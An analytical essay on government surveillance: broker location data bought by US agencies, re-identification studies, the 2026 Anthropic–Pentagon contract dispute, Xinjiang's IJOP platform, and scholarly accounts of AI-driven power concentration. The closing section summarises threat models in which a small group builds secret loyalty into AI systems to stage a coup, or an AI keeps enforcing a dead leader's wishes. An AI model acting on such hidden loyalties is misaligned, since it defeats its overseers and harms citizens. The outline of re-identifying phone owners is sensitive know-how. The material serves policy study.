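Much of the location data on the market comes from advertising. When someone opens a free weather app, for example, the app may auction the ad space on the screen by sending many bidders the phone's advertising identifier (a code that distinguishes it from other phones), the name of the app and often the user's location. Every bidder receives this data, even one that never buys an ad, so a broker can join the auctions just to collect it. Some brokers also pay developers to put tracking code in their apps.

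US Customs and Border Protection used advertising data to track people's movements, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, 2026). Such data often come from video games, dating services and fitness trackers. ICE bought similar tools that can follow the phones in a whole neighbourhood. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026).

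Other products more closely resemble a government's own files. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* lists a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, Thomson Reuters' database of personal records, and larger agreements with the data broker LexisNexis. In February 2026, the Border Patrol gained access to Clearview AI, which compares a photograph with faces collected from public web pages. It could serve as a fairly direct substitute for passport or licence photos at an agency that has no access to them.

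### Putting a name to a phone

An advertising identifier has no name attached, but the phone's movements usually identify its owner. A few lines of ordinary code can find where the phone's recorded positions cluster between midnight and 5 a.m., which is probably the owner's home. The cluster on weekday afternoons is probably their workplace.

Few people share any given pair of home and work locations. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Philippe Golle and Kurt Partridge (2009) used US data on where people live and work to count how many workers have the same pair. When the data showed only the county of each person's home and workplace, the median worker was in a group of about 35,000 people with the same pair. With census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents, the median group size was 21. With census blocks it was one, so at least half of all workers were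 unique.

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave locations only to the nearest antenna and times only to the nearest hour, yet four random points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Someone with access to the records who knew where a colleague had been at four different times could probably find the rest of the colleague's recorded movements.

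To identify someone from a unique location trace, however, the trace must still be matched to a name. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), John Krumm recorded the driving of 172 volunteers and located the typical home to within about 60 metres. But a circle of that radius covers about 1.1 hectares, enough for a dozen suburban houses, and an online directory gave the right name for only about 5% of the volunteers. Phones now record far more positions than Krumm's car receivers did, and brokers have much better directories, so the rate today should be considerably higher.

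Those directories draw partly on government records. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2014 that brokers collected voter registrations and bankruptcy records, as well as data on purchases and web browsing. A US agency that buys a name and address may therefore be buying information from a government record that another agency would not, or could not, give it directly.

Bought addresses also seem an incomplete substitute for state records. Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance, yet ICE still asked the tax office for addresses in 2025. It presumably expected the tax records to contain addresses that the brokers lacked or had wrong.

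### The intelligence agencies' own review

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked a panel of outside advisers to examine these purchases. Their report, ODNI (2022), stayed secret until June 2023. It covers commercially available information, meaning anything the general public can buy, but not stolen data or data a company hands over under a warrant or subpoena.

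Since anyone can buy this information, the agencies' rules class it as publicly available, like a newspaper article. The panel thought this reasoning was out of date. Brokers now sell the kind of information about nearly everyone that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person and justifying it, if they could get it at all. The panel said that sellers may remove names, but buyers can often restore them using other commercial data.

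The panel found the data clearly valuable for intelligence and did not want the purchases to stop. It noted that foreign spy services could buy the data too. Its most basic recommendation was that the agencies list the data they had. Earlier attempts to do this from purchasing records had failed, and the panel wrote that the agencies could not improve their handling of the data until they knew what they were doing with them.

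In September 2026, ODNI released its first public report on data purchases, which included some statistics on sensitive data and spending. The FBI, ICE and other law enforcement agencies are still not as transparent, according to Lawfare's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*.

### What US law allows

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The police in that case had obtained 127 days of locations without one. The ruling concerned data that the government demanded from a company, and agencies have taken the view that they may still buy the same kind of data on millions of people without going to court.

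The proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying information that they would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get, according to *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2024 with bipartisan support. Senator Rand Paul tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, but the bill did not become law.

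Section 702 lets agencies intercept foreigners' communications, including messages Americans send them, without individual warrants. A federal judge ruled in January 2025 that searching these communications for an American's messages without a warrant violates the Constitution.

Supporters of a ban on agencies buying data from brokers tied it to the renewal of Section 702 again in 2026. U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would extend Section 702 for four years and ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. But in June the House failed to pass even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). A lapse in Section 702 does not stop agencies from buying data from brokers, which they were still doing in November, and it removes the must-pass law to which supporters hoped to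 attach the ban.

Some limits apply to sellers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the federal regulator that had fined AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt's *location data*. The ruling makes phone companies a riskier source for brokers but leaves the trade in app data largely unaffected.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

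Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought publicly over this gap in the law in 2026. The department had bought Claude under a contract that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

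The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The administration also told other federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law offered too little protection, because buying Americans' data in bulk is already lawful. Such purchases were tolerable while an agency needed people to make sense of each file, but in Amodei's view they no longer were once AI could assemble the pieces. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* quoted the company as saying that such techniques "would have been unimaginable when Congress enacted the existing frameworks". The civil liberties groups that backed the company made the same point about purchases.

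The department's demand treated existing law as a sufficient limit. There is a good argument for this position: voters can replace Congress but not Anthropic's management, and a military that depends on a supplier to judge what counts as "mass surveillance" has let a private company make a public decision. The position does less to reassure citizens. John Peluso, who wrote the *Washington Examiner* article, thought existing laws would prevent a Chinese-style data state in America, but he named none of them and still wanted Congress to reconsider which data it lets companies sell.

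The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to press reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

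But the department had also used a second law. Challenges under that law go to the appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Katsas, who had also sided with the government over SAVE, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

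On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would agree, because it had overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

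These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles whether it may use AI to analyse bought data on the whole population. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would restrict the Pentagon only when it used Claude, whereas a ban on buying the data would apply whichever model it used.

### How much AI adds

Some people who study surveillance agree with Anthropic that AI models are the new factor. Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Kugler, in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*, that the bottleneck is now the speed of analysis rather than collection. Hamid gives the example of a request to find everyone who attended a protest and show where else they appear on the city's cameras.

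Listing the phones that were in a square at noon, and where each spent the night, is a simple database search that has long been possible. Reading each owner's posts, purchases and contacts to judge whether that person was an organiser is much slower. If the search returned 10,000 phones and an analyst spent an hour on each owner, the work would take more than five working years. A model that needed a minute per person would finish in a week. Before such models, this second task was probably limited by analysis, because the data were already for sale.

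### Observing people and having leverage over them

Bought data often show what people do in more detail than state records. Phone location data, for example, can show who went to a protest, which tax files do not. But anyone can leave a phone at home, and the people a government most wants to watch have the most reason to do so. It is much harder to live without a tax record, an identity document or a registered birth.

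The larger difference is that many administrative records also determine what people receive from the state. Changing one entry can stop a pension, as happened by mistake in Haryana, whereas deleting the same person from a broker's database would probably benefit them. Administrative data therefore give a state a way to withhold things from people, which bought data mostly do not.

| Task | Bought, intercepted or public data | Administrative data |
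|---|---|---|
| Find who attended a protest | Good for people who carried a phone | Almost useless |
| Find where someone sleeps | Good once a phone has a name | Good if the address is current |
| Establish citizenship or parentage | A guess | The official answer, though sometimes wrong |
| Stop a benefit or cancel a vote | Can suggest whom to target | Can be enough by itself |

Observation can still lead to coercion, but someone usually has to carry out the coercion. For example, Cox reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse financial data and have local police pull over people who are not suspected of any particular crime.

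Blackmail is a partial exception. Phone location data can reveal an affair or a visit to a clinic, and the intelligence panel warned that such data could damage people's reputations. A leader looking for compromising material on judges and legislators might find a broker's data as useful as their tax files.

Bought, intercepted and public data are most powerful when combined with state records. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, DHS has bought AI tools that combine social media monitoring with visa records to produce automatic threat assessments of foreigners. Officials can learn what a foreigner thinks from the posts and can revoke the person's visa. They could monitor a citizen's posts in the same way, but a citizen has no visa to revoke.

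Bought data can largely replace state records for finding and following people, at least where many people carry smartphones and brokers can sell data from them. It is a poor substitute for proof of legal status and cannot replace control over what the state provides. A court trying to collect a fine from a man who has moved house could buy data showing where his phone is at night and send a bailiff there, but it would still need the tax office to deduct the fine from his tax refund.

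## Police platforms in Xinjiang and the staff who act on alerts

A state that has data on people still needs staff to act on it. In June 2017, officials in southern Xinjiang had to deal with about 3,500 people a day whom a police computer system had flagged as suspicious. China's police have been linking records since about 2000 and can call on enormous numbers of people to act on them, so China is a good place to study whether enforcement capacity limits surveillance more than data does.

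### What the Xinjiang platform joined

Since late 2016, Chinese authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang on a massive scale. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates that "political education" camps held up to one million of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) helped officials choose whom to detain.

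Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer a version from November 2017. The investigators could read the app's code and rebuild many of its screens, but they never logged in, so they could not see how the central system worked.

The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries, electricity use and devices that detect nearby phones. It also receives data from petrol stations, where cameras read number plates and drivers must swipe their identity cards. The national identity number links each person's records.

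Much of the remaining data came from home visits. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly. The app prompted them to enter details such as a person's blood type, height, bank account and car colour. In Xinjiang, data and enforcement capacity were linked because the officials who visited homes also produced many of the records. The toy model treats the two as independent.

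### From an alert to a detention

Suppose a family uses more electricity than the platform considers normal:

1. The platform sends a local official an alert with the dates and the meter reading.
2. The official visits the family and asks for an explanation.
3. The official picks a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or "no explanation".
4. The official decides whether the police should investigate further.
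5. If they do, police may question members of the family and search their phones. The authorities then decide whether to leave them alone, watch them or detain them.

Police could act more quickly at checkpoints. Some checkpoints secretly collected identifying codes from people's phones, and officers could receive instructions through the police app to question someone or arrest them immediately.

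Most of the rules Human Rights Watch found were simple conditional statements. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, an official had to investigate. The platform also flagged people who stayed abroad "too long", people whose phones had dropped off the network, and relatives of anyone who had recently got a new phone number. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

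The searches in leaked police bulletins from June 2017 also look like ordinary database work, although ICIJ, the network of investigative journalists that published the bulletins, describes the platform as powered by artificial intelligence and said to predict crimes. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had obtained a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

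*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) describes a larger search. The police compared 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app with lists of people they already distrusted, and found 3,925 "unauthorized imams" among the users. A junior programmer could write any of these searches in an afternoon if the records shared an identity number.

The platform used some AI, including facial recognition at checkpoints. This helped officers identify people, but a simple rule could then determine whether someone was treated as suspicious.

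### One week in June 2017

The regional Communist Party command reported the results of one week's alerts in *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). From 19 to 25 June, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures:

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
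| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome listed | 419 | 2% |

Officials thus detained two-thirds of the people flagged, within days. They cannot have spent long on each case.

The proportion of flagged people who were detained ranged from 32% in Kezhou prefecture to 92% in Hotan. Those flagged in Hotan may have had more serious marks against them, or its officials may have been harsher. If its officials were harsher, Xinjiang resembles the occupied Netherlands, where survival rates varied widely between districts with the same register.

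The bulletin also describes problems with the records. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some phones were not registered under real names, and some people were using dead people's identity documents. The party command told officials to visit more households to solve these problems. The 200,000 visiting officials outnumbered the people flagged that week by about eight to one, although they were spread over the whole region and may not all have been on duty at once.

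This evidence supports part of the data-first view. Crude rules were enough to detain tens of thousands of people, so model capability did not limit the campaign. The platform had also already picked out the 5,508 people whom officials could not yet detain, so better addresses would probably have helped officials more than better predictions.

But the events of that week do not show that joining the records caused the detentions. The authorities had also built a dense network of street-corner police stations, put up checkpoints and opened the camps. With enough staff to run all of these, they could have rounded up people from simple lists, as the German occupiers did with far less data. The platform probably made the campaign faster and harder to escape, but nobody can say by how much.

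Crude rules were also enough because the authorities did not mind detaining harmless people. Official documents stated that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Finding the few people planning violence would have required much better analysis, but Human Rights Watch doubts that this was a central goal.

After the arrests, officials still had to decide whom to release. *The Karakax List* analyses a leaked file meant to help them do so, which covers 311 people from one county who had been in the camps and had relatives abroad. The file has 665 distinct rows, an average of more than two per person, and the rows for the same person differ mainly in the verdict. Officials had evidently recorded conflicting decisions about the same people, even with the evidence in one table.

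The work exhausted officials, and one lamented that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from carrying out the platform's tasks. The app scored officials on how well they performed these tasks, and those from ethnic minorities risked detention themselves if their superiors thought them disloyal. The app therefore gave the region's leaders more control over their staff as well as over residents.

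Xinjiang has kept expanding the data it holds. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, examined government documents from 2024 and 2025 that describe digitising medical, school, court and administrative records. A contract for one vocational school covers facial recognition equipment that tracks students' movements, meals and curfew compliance. The chips it specifies are too weak to fall under US export controls on AI chips, so those controls would not have stopped the project.

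### Sharp Eyes in the rest of China

China has also tried to combine police data elsewhere, with more mixed results. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nine government bodies launched the Sharp Eyes programme in 2015, which extended Skynet, an older network of city cameras, to the countryside. Sharp Eyes also collects number plates, phone numbers and WeChat accounts.

Integration platforms match faces and vehicles across public and private cameras and add their locations. CSET found such platforms in Xinjiang and at least four other provinces. Staff in command centres review footage, take reports from residents and send out the police.

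In Linyi, the pilot city, the local government connected cameras to residents' television sets so that people could watch the street from home and report a crime by pressing a button on the remote control. This suggests that the city had too few police to watch all its footage, a shortage that software can now do much to relieve.

As with social credit, agencies often had incompatible or incomplete data and did not share enough of it. In 2019 Beijing still wanted to build a platform that would let departments view one another's footage, starting with about 200,000 cameras. On the Xinjiang platform, when someone's identity card stopped appearing in the data, an official could select "left Xinjiang" as the reason. Human Rights Watch inferred that the platform was probably not connected to similar systems elsewhere, since a connection would have shown where the person was.

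Divided control may explain some of these gaps. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Kuo (2024), in *The Sentinel State*, that the Ministry of Public Security runs Skynet and local party committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes. Local governments, companies and housing estates paid for many of the Sharp Eyes cameras. The police have full access to Sharp Eyes, but it may be less advanced and less secure than Skynet.

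### Pei's argument for organisation

Pei's book argues that China's surveillance depends mainly on organisation and labour. The Communist Party has cells in companies, universities and neighbourhoods, and can have cell members watch people without putting those members on the police payroll. Party committees for political and legal affairs coordinate surveillance at every level of government.

This lets China manage with a fairly small secret police. Pei estimates that its main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population. At the same ratio, China would have about 8.4 million officers.

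In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million ordinary informants, not counting those recruited by the police. Two watch lists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners and members of banned religious groups. China may therefore have more informants than people on these lists.

Only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns people the party considers enemies, as Pei explained in Cheung's *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (2024). The rest describes what is happening in society at large. These reports help officials notice trouble early, but they are not close observation of millions of dissidents.

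Close observation takes far more people. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists this way would take at least 36 million people, 18 times the number of uniformed police.

Pei also thinks technology is easy to evade. A mask can defeat a facial recognition camera, and wrapping a phone in foil stops the police from tracking it. Knowing which colleague is an informant is much harder. Cameras also need constant cleaning, and local governments, which pay about 85% of domestic security costs, are short of money.

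Pei's evidence comes largely from yearbooks in which local governments describe their achievements. The yearbooks contain much about meetings, patrols and informants, but the technical details of surveillance systems are highly classified. Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the technology works in practice. The sources could therefore make labour look more important than it is.

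Pei also says that technology makes China's system much more effective than the Stasi. Police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as the traveller switches on their phone. The secret police force could be small partly because of this technology, as well as good organisation.

The argument is strongest when applied to other governments, which can import Chinese cameras but not a party with members in every workplace who can recruit informants. Lakana 360 likewise gave Mali's intelligence service new software but no extra officers.

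### Did digital surveillance increase arrests?

Two statistical studies test what technology added in China, though both examine systems that predate current language models.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that dictators spend money on keeping everyone fairly content because they do not know who their determined opponents are. If surveillance identifies the opponents, a government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

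Xu tested this on nearly 3,000 Chinese counties, using the gradual introduction of a police system called the Golden Shield. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Stopping petitioners this way required linked records and available officers, but hardly any analysis.

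About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005, before about 280 others did. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in the counties that had the system, depending on the statistical method. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew less in those counties.

Of these results, this one comes closest to testing data integration. It suggests that joined records and enforcement capacity are complements, since once the authorities had better information, they spent more on the people who could act on it. Xu, however, argues that digital surveillance relies less on human agents than older methods did. Both can be true if each arrest takes less work but the government makes more arrests.

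The spending figures are limited because they cover only two years after the first phase and include spending on ordinary crime-fighting. The early prefectures may also have had ambitious police chiefs who would have spent more anyway, although Xu found similar trends in the two groups before 2006.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Political arrests rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. This is a large relative increase, but it amounts to only about 60 extra known arrests a year across the pilot counties. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

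The list of political prisoners is incomplete. Human rights groups compiled it, and it gave Xu 4,531 usable detentions from the whole country over twelve years. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent more than three times as many people to camps in one week. The missing cases would not bias the result if they were equally common in both groups throughout the period. But if news of arrests started to spread more easily in the places that got cameras, the study would overstate the cameras' effect.

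### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares facial recognition contracts signed by Chinese police and other security agencies between 2013 and 2019 with 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. Police bought more of the technology after unrest, so simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading.

The researchers therefore used the weather, because unrest is more likely in some conditions than in others, especially when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. They examined whether weather that normally makes unrest more likely had a smaller effect in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

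A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together halved it. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by agencies outside public security had this effect.

The result for cameras is evidence against the strongest form of the data-first view, because more footage did little until software could recognise the people in it. But recognition also requires photographs with names attached. In 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people, which presumably required official photographs of most of them. In the toy model, facial recognition raised T, the share of records that the technology could join.

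Xu found that cameras increased arrests, whereas Beraja and colleagues found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest. These results are compatible because police can arrest more activists without preventing the next protest, and because the pilot counties' cameras fed into a system that already contained population databases.

The study by Beraja and colleagues also has limits. The weather was effectively random, but the AI purchases were not, so police who bought AI may also have improved in other ways. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations, such as a general enthusiasm for new technology and the effects of earlier unrest. The main estimate is not very precise. The unrest data come from news reports, and only about a quarter of the events were protests, while the rest were demands and threats.

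The study also found that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Better models can therefore replace some enforcement staff, at least those whose main job is to walk around looking for people.

### Which jobs AI can take over

Current AI can replace more of these people. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian research institute ASPI, reports that China uses language models to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), a Global Issues interview about these findings, also describes a system that analyses evidence for courts and recommends sentences.

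In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) argues that AI can reduce the party's reliance on human police. In an excerpt published by DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, Weber writes that language models are taking over work in command centres, where officers now watch screens and coordinate units. Anthropic similarly reports that a Chinese intelligence unit replaced teams of analysts with one office.

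The Xinjiang platform gives a rough idea of which jobs would remain:

| Task | Who did it in Xinjiang in 2017 | What current AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing something unusual | Simple rules and visiting officials | Most of it |
| Checking an explanation | An official at the door | Cases that other records can settle |
| Deciding whom to detain | Local officials and police | All of it, if leaders accept the errors |
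| Following someone in person | Police, local officials and informants | Very little |
| Detaining and guarding people | Police and camp staff | Very little |

If two officials had each spent four hours on every one of the 24,412 people flagged that week, the work would have occupied about 4,900 officials full-time. A model that could settle half of the cases from purchase records and phone data would free about 2,400 of them.

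Guarding detainees takes more staff in the long run than checking alerts. With one guard on duty for every 20 detainees, in three shifts, the 15,683 people sent to the camps that week would need about 2,350 guards, and a million detainees would need 150,000. A leaked manual sets the minimum stay at one year, according to ICIJ, so the camps would need guards long after officials had finished checking the alerts. Police robots in China still mostly support officers, so AI does not yet remove the need for human guards.

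AI could indirectly reduce the number of guards a government needs by letting it detain only the people it fears. This extends Xu's theory. It would have made little difference in Xinjiang, where the authorities wanted to detain many people, but it could matter a great deal to a government with a few thousand opponents and a small police force.

Those people are hard to find, however, if they have never opposed the government before. Pei argues that the Chinese system can monitor known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones. It might be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population turned against the government. Models could probably track the phones of twice as many people, so this estimate may already be out of date for remote monitoring, but it still seems reasonable for anything that requires a visit. Weber also regards people's unpredictability as the party's lasting weakness, especially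 when officials' mistakes cause hardship.

More staff would not always have helped either. Pei says that when protests against COVID-19 lockdowns broke out in November 2022, many officials were off duty because it was a Saturday, and those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. An AI model could have written a plan in seconds, but someone would still have had to approve it.

Surveillance can also make people restrict their own movements, which takes hardly any staff. Human Rights Watch interviewed a man it calls Alim. After his release from detention, he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and police told him to avoid public places. After a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks and stopped going to internet cafés with a friend.

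Alim had already been detained, so he had good reason to take the alarms seriously. People who have never seen a punishment may react differently. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. A government that wants the fear to last probably has to keep punishing some people, and it still needs officers for anything harsher than a blocked ticket or a stopped payment.

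## What this implies for accounts of how AI could concentrate power

The officials who acted on Xinjiang's alerts could, at least in principle, have refused. Much of the writing on AI and power concentration asks what a leader could do without needing such people. There are four main accounts. AI might help a small group stage a coup, gradually make citizens unnecessary to the state, let a totalitarian regime last, or help an elected leader wear down a democracy from within. Joined administrative data matter a great deal to some steps in these accounts and hardly at all to others:

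| Account | Step | Joined administrative data |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse | Irrelevant |
| | A small group seizes power | Irrelevant |
| | The new rulers find opponents and govern | Needed |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces workers, taxpayers and police | Irrelevant |
| | The state stops protests early | Helpful |
| | People live on payments the state can withdraw | Needed |
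| Lasting totalitarianism | A regime dominates much of the world | Irrelevant |
| | It suppresses resistance at home | Helpful |
| | It survives the death of its leader | Slightly helpful |
| Democratic erosion | The leader gains control of the civil service | Helpful |
| | The government enforces rules on everyone, or on chosen opponents | Needed |

### Coups with few accomplices

Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to take the streets and officials to obey the new orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. In their scenario, a small group gets AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, hackers and planners. It makes them loyal to itself, either openly, because it heads the government or company that runs them, or secretly, by building the loyalty in. If nobody else has comparable AI, the group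 can take power with very few human helpers.

Plotters who want to arrest the cabinet and occupy the television stations need to know where a few dozen people are. They do not need joined administrative records for this, and tax files would add little.

Records matter once the plotters have to govern. Suppose 300,000 civil servants go on strike against the new rulers. If the payroll is linked to attendance records, the rulers can stop the pay of everyone who stayed at home, without sending a single soldier. If it is not, they have to pay everyone, pay no one, or guess. (If AI can already do the strikers' jobs, they may not care.)

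New rulers also inherit any records their predecessors linked, much as the German occupiers of the Netherlands inherited its population register. A democracy that links its records for good reasons may therefore shorten the weeks when a new regime is most vulnerable.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose power without anyone planning it. Governments treat their citizens tolerably partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, which limits how badly the regime can treat their families. If AI does most of the work, taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on wages, and machines can replace many of the police. The government then has less reason to listen to voters, even if elections continue. The paper compares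 this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

They think the loss could become permanent. In their most extreme scenario, power passes entirely to AI systems, so their account is only partly about power concentration. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence.

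The main mechanism here is economic and does not involve joined records. A tax office that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would need less information about ordinary people than it does now.

Benefit records, however, would become far more important if people came to live on redistributed AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would then gain economic leverage over them. Losing a benefit is far more harmful when it makes up all of a person's income than when it makes up a tenth. The state would need only a link between the payment system and a police file to punish almost anyone. This is probably the most important connection between gradual disempowerment and administrative data, and it would arise from a policy meant to protect people.

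Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to predict and stop unrest before it can put pressure on them. An early example is Moscow, where metro passengers can pay with their faces through a system called Sfera, which also draws on passport and local government databases. According to Sania and colleagues, by 2022 the police had used Sfera to detain 141 residents over protests, and many past protesters reported being arrested just before public holidays. The number is small for a city of more than 12 million, but the police may have needed to stop only the people who would have organised the next protest.

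### Regimes that outlive their leaders

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long for inherent reasons or just by luck. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he argued that succession was the key reason. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. A regime could try to shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any move towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

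Caplan later estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand (Econlib 2008), though he admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* divides the path into two steps: a regime first has to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competitors, domestic resistance, and political and social change. No regime has come close to this, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI and other new technologies might make it possible.

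Joined records help a regime suppress resistance at home, though not conquer other countries. Suppression may need less surveillance than one might think. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argued that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that gave up this ambition could concentrate on the few thousand people able to organise against it, and could join their files by hand.

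Records help a dictator less with succession. He could check each candidate's money, travel and relatives, much as Iranian security units vetted candidates for official posts. But a candidate who has hidden doubts for twenty years has the same file as one who never had any. Deng inherited Mao's party and police and still loosened control. A longer-lived leader, or an AI system that kept enforcing a dead leader's wishes, would do much more to solve the succession problem Caplan describes than any database.

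### Elected leaders and the civil service

Recent work on democracies starts from the observation that presidents do not really control their own governments. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) recalls that decisions at the US Justice Department, where he worked, were decentralised, information was siloed and civil servants had enormous autonomy, because nobody can direct millions of employees. In a response, DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional".

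Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this constraint in five ways. AI could create emergencies that justify special powers, make it possible to enforce every law, flood the public with government messages, hide military decisions inside systems that outsiders cannot examine, and apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, will be enough for all five.

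Administrative data matter most for enforcement. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues orders to officers. The system would have to join visa, border and address records, and it would still need officers to carry out the orders. If each arrest took two officers one day, a million arrests would occupy about 9,000 officers for a year, not counting detention or deportation. A million fines or cancelled licences would need almost no officers, so total enforcement is much more plausible for penalties like these.

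Selective enforcement may be the greater danger. Most people have broken some rule, such as filing a form late or building a shed without a permit. Joined records let a government list all of an opponent's violations without searching agency by agency. It can then pursue the most damaging ones, and every case it brings can be lawful.

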